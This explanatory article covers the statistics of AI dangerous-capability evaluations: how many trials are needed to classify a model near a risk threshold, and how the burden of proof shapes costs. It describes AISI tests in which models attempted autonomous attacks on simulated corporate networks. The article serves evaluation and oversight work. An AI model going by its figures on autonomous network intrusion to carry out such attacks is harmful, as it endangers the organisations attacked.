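# Why safety evaluations cost most for models just below a risk threshold

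## What it means to classify a model against a risk threshold

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and which protections it will add if the tests find them. Most of these policies contain a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Classifying a model means deciding whether it is below the threshold or has reached it. Evaluators can't observe this directly, so they run the model on test tasks and infer the answer from how often it succeeds. A dozen runs may be enough for a model far from the threshold, but a model close to it can require thousands.

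### Trials and success rates

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how these evaluations are usually built. Evaluators choose a suite of tasks that represent the feared misuse, then try to get a high score out of the model. A real attacker would look for good prompts and tools and let the model work for a long time, so evaluators have to do the same. This effort is called elicitation.

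An example of such an evaluation is the April 2026 test described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The test used a simulated corporate network that AISI built, called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, worked as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next without human help. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

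Each of those attempts is a trial, meaning one run of the model on one task, which evaluators score as a success or a failure. Trials of the same model on the same task can have different results because language models choose their output partly at random, and in a long attack one early choice can lead to a dead end. The model's success rate is the share of trials in which it would succeed in the long run. Evaluators can only estimate this rate, and ten trials give a poor estimate. Three successes in ten suggest a rate of 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that the result leaves plausible, runs from about 7% to about 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, which gives an interval from about 26% to 88%. The later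 version may well be the better attacker, but ten trials of each version are too few to prove it.

A success rate also depends on the set-up in which the model is tested. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near the 100-million-token limit, and expects that a higher limit would have improved its results. When a test consists of many tasks, the rate is an average over tasks as well as runs. For instance, AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, short exercises in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text.

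### Policies as if-then rules

Under the general form of these policies described by Karnofsky (2024) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment if necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for cybersecurity. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still calls the earlier document the foundation of its approach. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such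 a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Regulators have adopted the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to risk tiers that are "measurable".

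### From a verbal threshold to a number

A risk threshold usually starts as a written description of a capability. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, describes a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Developers cannot measure this directly, since they would have to give novices the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Instead, they use a proxy test, a set of tasks that are safe to run and whose results should track the capability.

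*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a threat to a threshold that can be tested, using the example of an official who has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official starts with the threat that software developers at a critical infrastructure plant, who have no security training, might use the model to attack their employer. The official then asks which capability these developers lack. They can already program and know the plant, but they can't move from one machine to others in the same network while running malicious code. Finally, the official sets the level at which this ability becomes dangerous, for example when the model's code would very probably escape detection by standard security products. An evaluator can then build a test network with those products installed, run the model on it repeatedly,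 and set a success rate that counts as reaching the threshold.

OpenAI works in a similar way. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score that reaches one is a sign that the model may have the capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the score together with other evidence and can order further work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, before it makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Shah and colleagues likewise describe mapping each capability threshold to a concrete, measurable score.

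Many thresholds are not stated as numbers, at least in public. Microsoft describes its thresholds as qualitative and says this gives it flexibility while the science is young. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses both numerical and qualitative criteria, such as cutting an expert attacker's costs "by at least 10x" and a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The clearest number in METR's comparison comes from xAI, which requires that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. That figure measures how reliably the system refuses more than what it could do without its safeguards. Developers also sometimes rely on evidence other than test scores. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether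 Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research work, after the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

When a threshold is stated only in words, more trials can at best show where the model stands on the proxy, not whether the proxy tracks the danger. Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should correspond closely to the threat, be reasonably convenient to measure, and allow experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They want developers to secure that agreement at the design stage by defining the threshold clearly. A clear definition helps, but it does not guarantee a clear result. If the threshold is a success rate of 20% and the model succeeds in 19 or 21 trials out of 100, the experts can agree on what the threshold means and still not know which side of it the model is on.

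### The gap, the two errors, and two kinds of proof

The gap is the distance, in percentage points, between a model's true success rate and the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a gap of ten points, and one that succeeds 19% of the time has a gap of one point. A model is borderline if its gap is too small for evaluators to tell which side of the threshold it is on with the trials their budget allows, so whether a model is borderline depends partly on the budget.

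Evaluators can make two kinds of error. A false clearance occurs when they declare a model below the threshold although it is at or above it, which may put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm occurs when they fail to clear a model that is below the threshold, which places restrictions on a harmless model. Gekker and colleagues add that if an evaluation is too strict too often, people may stop trusting it by the time a real risk appears. The highest probability of error that evaluators will tolerate is α for a false clearance and β for a false alarm. For a given number of trials, they can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If they clear only models that never succeed, they will seldom clear a dangerous one, but they will also hold back many models that are safely below the threshold and happened to succeed once. Since the harm from a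 false clearance is potentially much greater, it makes sense to set α lower than β.

Evaluators may want to rule a model out, which means showing with a stated confidence that it is below the threshold, or to rule it in, which means showing with a stated confidence that it is at or above the threshold. A test can easily do neither. Suppose the threshold on AISI's simulated network were a 20% success rate (AISI set no such threshold) and evaluators wanted 95% confidence. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten trials. A model at exactly 20% would do at least that well about 32% of the time, so this version is not ruled in. The later version succeeded in six, and is ruled in because a model at 20% would do at least that well less than 1% of the time. Ten trials are too few to rule out either version or any other model, since a model at 20% has about an 11% chance of failing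 all ten. The chance that it fails every trial drops below 5% only at 14 trials.

Safety policies mostly call for developers to rule out dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues explain that developers typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability for misuse and so needs no mitigations, an argument they call "inability". If the argument fails, a cautious developer acts as if the model might have the capability. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced stricter security controls for an upcoming model, Astra, saying it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

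The later evidence on the Astra models was much more decisive, even though it came from few trials. AISI tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network, which leaves little statistical doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds any threshold much lower than that. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

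### A worked example

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time on a dangerous task of this kind, such as taking over a simulated network. The 20% threshold is chosen for convenience and doesn't come from any company's policy. The developer accepts at most a 5% chance of a false clearance, so α is 0.05. This limit is hardest to meet for a model with a success rate of exactly 20%, because more capable models succeed more often and are easier to catch. The developer also accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm for a model that is below the threshold by the gap the evaluators planned for, so β is 0.20 and such a model should have an 80% chance of being cleared.

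If evaluators fix the number of trials beforehand, they need about 80 to classify a model with a true success rate of 10% as below the threshold, and nearly 10,000 for a model at 19%. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the model's true success rate and the threshold.

Constantin's figures from Zero Energy give a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. If every trial cost the same, 80 trials would come to about $13,000 and nearly 10,000 trials to more than $1.6 million. Run one after another, the longer series would take about seventeen years. Evaluators would run many trials at once, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them.

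## How many trials a given distance from the threshold requires

The number of trials needed depends on how widely observed success rates scatter around the true rate. If a model's true rate is p, the typical scatter over n trials, called the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model at the 20% threshold, the standard error is 4 percentage points over 100 trials and 2 points over 400, so evaluators must run four times as many trials to halve it. Telling a model at 19% from one at 20% requires a standard error of less than half a point, which is why it takes nearly 10,000 trials.

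### The fixed-size formula

In a fixed-size test, evaluators choose the number of trials and a cutoff before they start, and clear the model if its observed success rate is below the cutoff. Let p₀ be the threshold, and let p₁ be a lower true success rate at which evaluators want to be able to clear a model. The cutoff has to be low enough to catch a model at p₀ and high enough to clear one at p₁.

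A model exactly at the threshold must have at most a probability α of scoring below the cutoff. Over many trials, observed rates follow a normal distribution around the true rate. Evaluators can therefore place the cutoff z_α standard errors below the threshold, where z_α is chosen so that a share α of the distribution lies more than z_α standard errors below the mean. For α = 0.05, z_α is 1.645.

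cutoff = p₀ − z_α·√(p₀(1−p₀)/n)

A model at p₁ should score below the cutoff with a probability of at least 1−β, the power of the test, so the cutoff must also be at least z_β standard errors above p₁. For 80% power (β = 0.20), z_β is 0.842.

cutoff = p₁ + z_β·√(p₁(1−p₁)/n)

With too few trials, no cutoff meets both conditions. The smallest sufficient n is the one at which the two expressions are equal, and solving for it gives

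n = (z_α·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1−p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a model at 10%, the first term in the numerator is 1.645 × 0.4 = 0.658 and the second is 0.842 × 0.3 = 0.253, which add up to 0.911. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 gives 9.11, and squaring that gives 83 trials.

Factories use the same formula for quality control. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of a manager who wants to detect a rise in the share of defective products from 10% to 20%. If the manager accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise, they have to inspect 102 items. NIST also gives a correction for small samples that adds 1 divided by the gap between the two rates, which brings the total to 112. In the worked example, it would raise 83 trials to 93.

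The table applies the uncorrected formula to the worked example, for models at different distances below the 20% threshold.

| True success rate | Gap | Trials needed | Clear the model if its observed rate is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 points | 32 | 8.4% |
| 10% | 10 points | 83 | 12.8% |
| 15% | 5 points | 368 | 16.6% |
| 18% | 2 points | about 2,410 | 18.7% |
| 19% | 1 point | about 9,770 | 19.3% |

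A model at 19% needs about 118 times as many trials as one at 10%, and about 300 times as many as one at 5%. Halving the gap from ten points to five multiplies the number of trials by 4.4 rather than 4, because results also scatter more at 15% than at 10%. This effect fades closer to the threshold. For a 20% threshold and these two error limits, the number of trials there is almost exactly 1 divided by the square of the gap, with the gap written as a fraction. A gap of half a point would therefore take about 40,000 trials.

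Requiring more confidence adds comparatively few trials. If the developer tolerated a false clearance only once in a thousand cases instead of once in twenty, a limit fifty times stricter, a model at 10% would need 222 trials instead of 83, which is less than three times as many. Relaxing α therefore does little to help a developer short of trials. Finding a test on which the model is further from the threshold could reduce the number needed far more.

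### How much evidence one trial gives

The inverse square can also be derived from the evidence in a single trial. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model's success rate is 10% or 20%. A failure is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as likely at 10% as at 20%, and a success is half as likely. These ratios multiply across independent trials, so their natural logarithms add. Each failure therefore adds 0.118 to the total evidence for the 10% rate, and each success subtracts 0.693.

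If the true rate is 10%, the average trial contributes 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.037. This average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the true rate from the threshold. For trials that end in success or failure, the general expression, with natural logarithms, is

KL(p, p₀) = p·ln(p/p₀) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−p₀))

For a model at 19% it is only about 0.00032, less than a hundredth of the figure for a model at 10%. When the gap is small, the expression simplifies to

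KL ≈ gap² / (2·p₀(1−p₀))

The gap is squared because narrowing it reduces the evidence from each trial in two ways. First, each result does less to tell the two failure rates apart, since models at 19% and 20% fail almost equally often. Second, the mix of failures and successes is almost the same as for a model at the threshold, so the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. The simplified expression understates the evidence far from the threshold. For a model at 10%, it gives 0.031 instead of 0.037.

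To keep false clearances to 5%, evaluators can require a record that is twenty times as likely at the lower rate as at the threshold, because a model at the threshold will produce such a record at most one time in twenty. On the logarithmic scale, the required total is ln(20), or about 3.0. A model at 10% averages 0.037 per trial and reaches that total in about 82 trials on average, while a model at 19% takes about 9,500. These counts nearly match the table partly because the fixed-size formula amounts to dividing a constant by the KL divergence, and that constant happens to be 3.1 for 80% power. For 95% power it would be 5.4.

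In general, a better testing procedure can't avoid the inverse-square growth in the number of trials. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of test points that any method needs to estimate a language model's score, and both grow with the inverse square of the permitted error. The paper treats deciding whether a score exceeds a threshold as the same problem, with the permitted error set by the score's distance from the threshold. The lower bound assumes only that scores lie within a fixed range, so a method that uses more knowledge about the tasks can do better. The paper's own method groups questions on which the model performs similarly and concentrates on the groups with the most uncertainty. On three standard benchmarks, it needed 20 to 40% fewer questions to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4o at the same accuracy. With a saving of that size, a model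 at 19% would still need thousands of trials.

The same pattern holds when a second AI model judges the results and sometimes makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) finds that, with the same imperfect judge, a highly reliable model is easier to certify than a marginal one.

### Records with no successes

A model that never succeeds takes the fewest trials to clear. If its true success rate were at the threshold, p₀, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1−p₀)ⁿ, and evaluators can clear it once this chance falls to α. That takes ln(1/α) / −ln(1−p₀) trials, or roughly ln(1/α)/p₀ when the threshold is low. With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a 20% threshold takes 14 trials and a 1% threshold takes 299.

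The denominator, −ln(1−p₀), is the KL divergence between a success rate of zero and the threshold. For a 20% threshold it is 0.223 per trial, six times the average for a model with a 10% success rate. Evaluators should use this exact calculation for a model that never succeeds, because the bell-curve formula fails in that case. That formula would give only 11 trials, and a model with a 20% success rate has an 8.6% chance of failing all 11.

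Some models are tested in fewer than 14 trials. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only about five times each at that limit. None of the five models finished the attack. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten trials leave any success rate up to 26% plausible, and five failures in five trials leave any rate up to 45%. The older models also had about 15 runs each of up to 10 million tokens. Fifteen failures rule out a 20% success rate, but only for attackers who use no more than 10 million tokens. Even if all 12 runs that Constantin reports for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy had failed, they would have been two too few to rule out a 20% rate.

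When a test records no errors, it is better to report an upper limit on the error rate than a rate of zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, does this for an evaluator that raised no false signals in a control group of 20 components. The paper reports a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false signals, which is below a preset tolerance of 20%.

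Ruling out rarer behaviour takes many more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of test questions that developers and researchers use to show that models are safe. If a model produces no harmful output during the test, ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the sets has, and 0.01% takes almost 30,000. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts, so a model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all of them. The number of prompts required grows in proportion to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the harm rate to be ruled out, rather than 1/p₀², because a model that never fails the test adds no random variation to the results.

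Kaur still sees some use for such test sets. If a model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, we can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. A clean record on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, lowers this limit to 0.14%. Comparing two models requires many more prompts than bounding the rate of one. To show with 80% power that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model, because the difference is only half a percentage point and both rates are uncertain.

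These counts apply to independent trials. Kaur warns that a human expert who sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the model's last answer, has run only one trial. To get a second trial, the developer has to start the attack again with a different expert or random seed.

### Allowing a few successes

A rule that allows no successes requires fewer trials, but in the worked example it would hold back about half of all models with a true rate of 5%. Evaluators can avoid this by allowing a few successes and running more trials. The table gives the smallest number of trials that keeps the chance of a false clearance to 5%.

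| Successes allowed | Trials for a 20% threshold | Chance of clearing a model at 5% | Chance of clearing a model at 10% | Trials for a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 49% | 23% | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 70% | 34% | 473 |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 41% | 628 |
| 3 | 37 | 89% | 49% | 773 |

Allowing one success instead of none adds eight trials at the 20% threshold and 174 at the 1% threshold. At the 20% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 5% reaches the 80% chance of clearance that the developer wants when evaluators allow two successes in 30 trials. The bell-curve formula gives 32 trials. For a model with a true success rate of 10% to reach the same chance, evaluators have to allow ten successes in 82 trials.

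A harmful output can even be weak evidence of safety. Kaur compares a model with a harm rate of 1% to one with half that rate, over 520 prompts. A clean record favours the safer model by a factor of nearly 14. One harmful output still favours it by a factor of nearly 7, because the more harmful model would produce about five on average. If the rates are instead 0.1% and half that, the more harmful model would produce only about one harmful output in every two runs of the test, so one such output in a single run favours the more harmful model by a factor of about 1.5.

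Evaluators have to decide how many successes to allow before they see any results. Suppose they plan 14 trials, see one success, extend the test to 22, see a second and extend it again to 30. Each row of the table meets the 5% limit on its own, but a model with a 20% success rate gets three chances to pass and will do so about 8.5% of the time. Sequential tests, which let evaluators look at the results as they arrive, have to correct for these extra chances.

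### Concluding that a capability is absent

Showing that a model does something less often than a policy allows is harder than reporting that it didn't do it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model's rate is below the threshold as a statistical hypothesis to be tested. Evaluators start by assuming that the rate is at or above the threshold. After n trials with k successes, they calculate the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would succeed k times or fewer. If that probability is no more than the significance level α, they can conclude that the rate is below the threshold.

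This test is exact because it counts the possible outcomes directly instead of using the bell curve. In 83 trials, a model at 20% has a 4.1% chance of ten or fewer successes and a 7.6% chance of eleven or fewer, so evaluators can clear a model with ten successes but not one with eleven. Because the cutoff must be a whole number, the false-clearance rate is slightly below 5%, and the chance of clearing a model at 10% is 79.5% rather than 80%. With 82 trials and the same cutoff, that chance is just above 80%, so the formula is off by one trial.

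Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give the chance of clearance for every possible true rate. With 83 trials, a model with a true rate of 5% almost always passes, but one at 15% passes only 28% of the time and one at 19% only 6.5% of the time. The model at 19% is barely more likely to pass than one at the threshold, so its failure to pass is very little evidence about which side of the threshold it is on. A developer who planned for a gap of ten points when the true gap was one would therefore learn little from 83 trials.

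A reanalysis of published data showed that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered test has too few trials to be likely to clear a model that is below the threshold. In the extreme case of ten trials against a 20% threshold, no model could pass, even with zero successes. A report that the model "did not succeed" would be true, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the model lacks the capability.

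Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also adjust for the number of capabilities that a developer tests. If a model reaches the threshold for ten capabilities and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of missing this, the chance of at least one false clearance is about 40%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. For ten capabilities, α becomes 0.5%, and clearing a model on a clean record at a 20% threshold takes 24 trials instead of 14. They also provide the Simes correction, which accounts for how the test results rank against one another.

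### Tasks with several steps

Attackers can try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt may still be dangerous. A model that completes an attack in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. To keep the risk from a long campaign low, evaluators may have to rule out even a very small success rate per attempt, and for a long task that can take more complete runs than they can carry out.

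Evaluators can learn more from each test by looking at the steps within the task. On The Last Ones, for instance, AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed a more formal method. They divide a task into milestones that the model has to pass in order, then run the model several times from a separate starting point just before each one. If the model fails every run at every milestone, its chance of passing them all in succession must be very small.

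*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred from such a record about a campaign of many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. Under what the paper calls full reset, every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, so success requires passing all the milestones in a row. An intruder whom defenders throw out of a network after each mistake is close to this case. Under full retention, the attacker keeps each milestone already passed and loses only the failed attempt. An intruder who keeps a stolen password while trying the next step is close to full retention.

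The paper's main example has four milestones with ten failures at each, and requires 97.5% confidence that the whole campaign has at most a 1% chance of success. The forty failures limit the four success rates jointly. If the rates are equal, they can be at most 8.8%, because at that rate the chance of forty failures in a row is 2.5%. The rates could also be unequal, but the chance of passing all four milestones without a failure is the product of the rates, which is largest when they are equal.

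If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is about 6 in 100,000. Under full reset, a run of four successes could end at any of 166 points in a campaign of 169 attempts. Multiplying 166 by 6 in 100,000 gives just under 1%, so the record supports the claim for 169 attempts. This calculation slightly overstates the risk, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a computer-assisted proof to extend the limit to 185 attempts.

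Under full retention, the attacker needs four successes in total, regardless of how many failures come between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and about 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty failures support the claim for only ten attempts.

The difference between full reset and full retention grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a developer wants to limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task. The model would have to fail about 1,200 test runs in a row under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. The required number of runs grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts under full reset and in direct proportion to it under full retention.

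Many real tasks save progress only at certain milestones, called checkpoints. An attacker who can retry many times will almost certainly get through a short stretch between checkpoints eventually, but a long stretch can remain very hard. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of rare risks, the most efficient plan divides the test runs equally among the milestones in the hard stretches and assigns almost none to those in the easy stretches. A developer therefore has to know how an attacker would lose progress before deciding where to test.

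The example with forty failures comes from Phuong and colleagues' tests of two of Google's early Gemini models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unaided runs at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing the task in a single full run was below 1 in 2,700, and made no claim about longer campaigns. The figures of 169 and ten attempts depend on the milestone model, which assumes that the attacker has no alternative route and can't skip a milestone. It also assumes that an AI model is never more likely to pass a milestone during a real attack than from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this last assumption. They cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often models complete the whole task.

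The assumption can fail when a hidden cause affects a whole campaign. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in one campaign out of ten the model finds an approach that makes every step succeed, while in the other nine every step fails. Separate tests of each milestone, each from a fresh start, would show a 10% success rate. With two attempts, the milestone model would give a 1% chance of completing both, but the true chance is 10%.

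## Why the cost falls on models just below the threshold

The number of trials needed depends on how far a model is from the threshold and hardly at all on which side it is on. Models just below the threshold still cost the most to evaluate under most safety policies, because these policies require developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is harder than proving that it has one.

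### Equal gaps cost almost the same

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove how few trials a test can get by with on average. They consider tests that check the results after every trial and stop only when the evidence contradicts a starting assumption, such as "this model's success rate is at least 20%". If the assumption is true, the test may stop with a probability of at most α. If it is false, the test must stop eventually, and the average number of trials is at least

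ln(1/α) / KL(p, p₀)

With α at 5%, ruling out a model at 19% takes at least 9,465 trials on average, and ruling in a model at 21% takes at least 9,705. The lower side takes about 2.5% fewer trials because results scatter less when the success rate is further from 50%. The difference is larger ten points from the threshold, where a model at 10% takes at least 82 trials and one at 30% takes at least 106. For thresholds above 50%, the upper side takes fewer trials.

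By contrast, when the starting assumption is true, as it is for a model at 21%, the test has at least a 95% chance of never stopping. Someone then has to end it, and the policy determines what happens to the model.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof lies with the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Most frontier safety policies place it on the developer, who has to add safeguards unless tests rule out danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that developers and manufacturers in other high-risk industries already have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that AI developers do the same with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe.

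The European Food Safety Authority applies the same principle to pesticides. Under its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, if early screening can't exclude a risk, later studies start from the assumption that the pesticide harms bees unless the data show otherwise. The agency notes that studies usually start from the assumption that the pesticide has no effect, and that people often mistake a failure to disprove this for evidence that it is true.

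Suppose the developer in the worked example must rule out danger and plans 100 trials. Evaluators can clear a model that succeeds in 13 or fewer, because a model with a true success rate of 20% has only a 4.7% chance of scoring that low. A model at 10% passes about 88% of the time, one at 15% about 35%, and one at 19% less than 8%.

If a model at 21% fails to pass, the developer can stop testing and add the safeguards the policy requires, which it could have done after ten trials or without testing at all. Adding safeguards would also end the testing for a model at 15%, but the policy doesn't require them for that model. The developer therefore has a reason to keep testing, even though an 80% chance of clearance would take 368 trials.

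The developer doesn't know the true rate. Twenty successes in 100 trials are about equally likely at 19% and 21%, so a developer may pay for thousands more trials on a model that turns out to be above the threshold. That model would have been classified correctly without them, but for a model at 19%, the developer can avoid a false alarm only by running them.

Pharmaceutical companies face similar incentives. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gathers evidence and a regulator that evaluates it. An early version of the paper focuses on companies that stop testing sooner than the regulator would when the results are good and give up later when they are bad. A developer whose model succeeds in 15 of 100 trials has the same reason not to give up.

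A developer may even test a model it expects to be above the threshold, hoping to pass by luck. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, point out that a lower standard of evidence encourages drug companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. In the worked example, a model at exactly 20% has a 4.7% chance of passing. If each trial costs $168, the median for a successful run on Zero Energy, the whole test costs $16,800. Testing the model is then profitable on average if clearance is worth more than about $360,000 to the developer. With α at 0.1%, clearance would have to be worth at least $16.8 million.

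Placing the burden of proof on developers can also reduce safety. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Reframing the burden of proof*, one participant worries that overly rigorous rules could keep a responsible developer from being the first to deploy a very capable system, which would benefit less responsible developers. False alarms about models just below the threshold would add to this problem.

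### Proof by example

Some thresholds depend on whether a model can do something at all, rather than how often it succeeds, so one verified success is enough to show that a model has reached them. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, and AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

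The same model failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on the systems that control industrial equipment (operational technology). AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the simulation. About a month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as the journalist Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Neither the earlier failures nor the newer version's success proves whether the earlier version could have completed it.

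Asking whether a model can do something at all sets the threshold at a success rate of zero. A model with a rate of zero never succeeds, so a single success shows that a model is above the threshold. A model with success rate p takes 1/p trials on average to succeed once, which is five trials at 20% and 100 at 1%. No number of failures can rule out every rate above zero, because the number needed to show that a model is below a threshold grows without limit as the threshold approaches zero.

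Kaur argues that a reproduced success should change our beliefs much more than a record without successes. If a test procedure has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a success, a reproduced success favours the hypothesis that the model is capable by a factor of 100. A record without successes barely favours either hypothesis, because a capable model that rarely succeeds would probably produce the same record. Kaur says this is true for any number of trials, but it is true only if the model's successes are so rare that evaluators would probably miss them anyway.

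A capable model can also fail because evaluators haven't found the right way to use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper limit. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each.

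In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) also think it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous capability but harder to show that it doesn't. They recommend training the model on demonstrations of the task to bring out hidden abilities, and testing it on easier versions of the task. A model that fails even the easier versions has a margin of safety, which a model just below the threshold is unlikely to have.

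Proof by example doesn't work for a success-rate threshold like the 20% in the worked example. One success in 14 trials shows that the model can do the task, but not that its success rate reaches 20%. That result is 2.3 times as likely with a true rate of 10% as with a true rate of 20%.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a proxy test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. This seems to reverse the asymmetry. For example, a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. Which result is more informative depends on how hard the test is compared with the real task. Failing a much easier test is strong evidence of safety, while passing a test as hard as the real task is strong evidence of danger.

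### When evaluators have to show danger

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. If a policy requires safeguards only once evaluators have shown that a model is dangerous, the models just above the threshold are the hard cases. The table shows what happens under each rule when the tests are inconclusive.

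| Rule | Model just below the threshold | Model just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must rule danger out | **Hard case.** It gets safeguards it doesn't need, unless more trials clear it. | It gets the safeguards it needs, and testing can stop at any time. |
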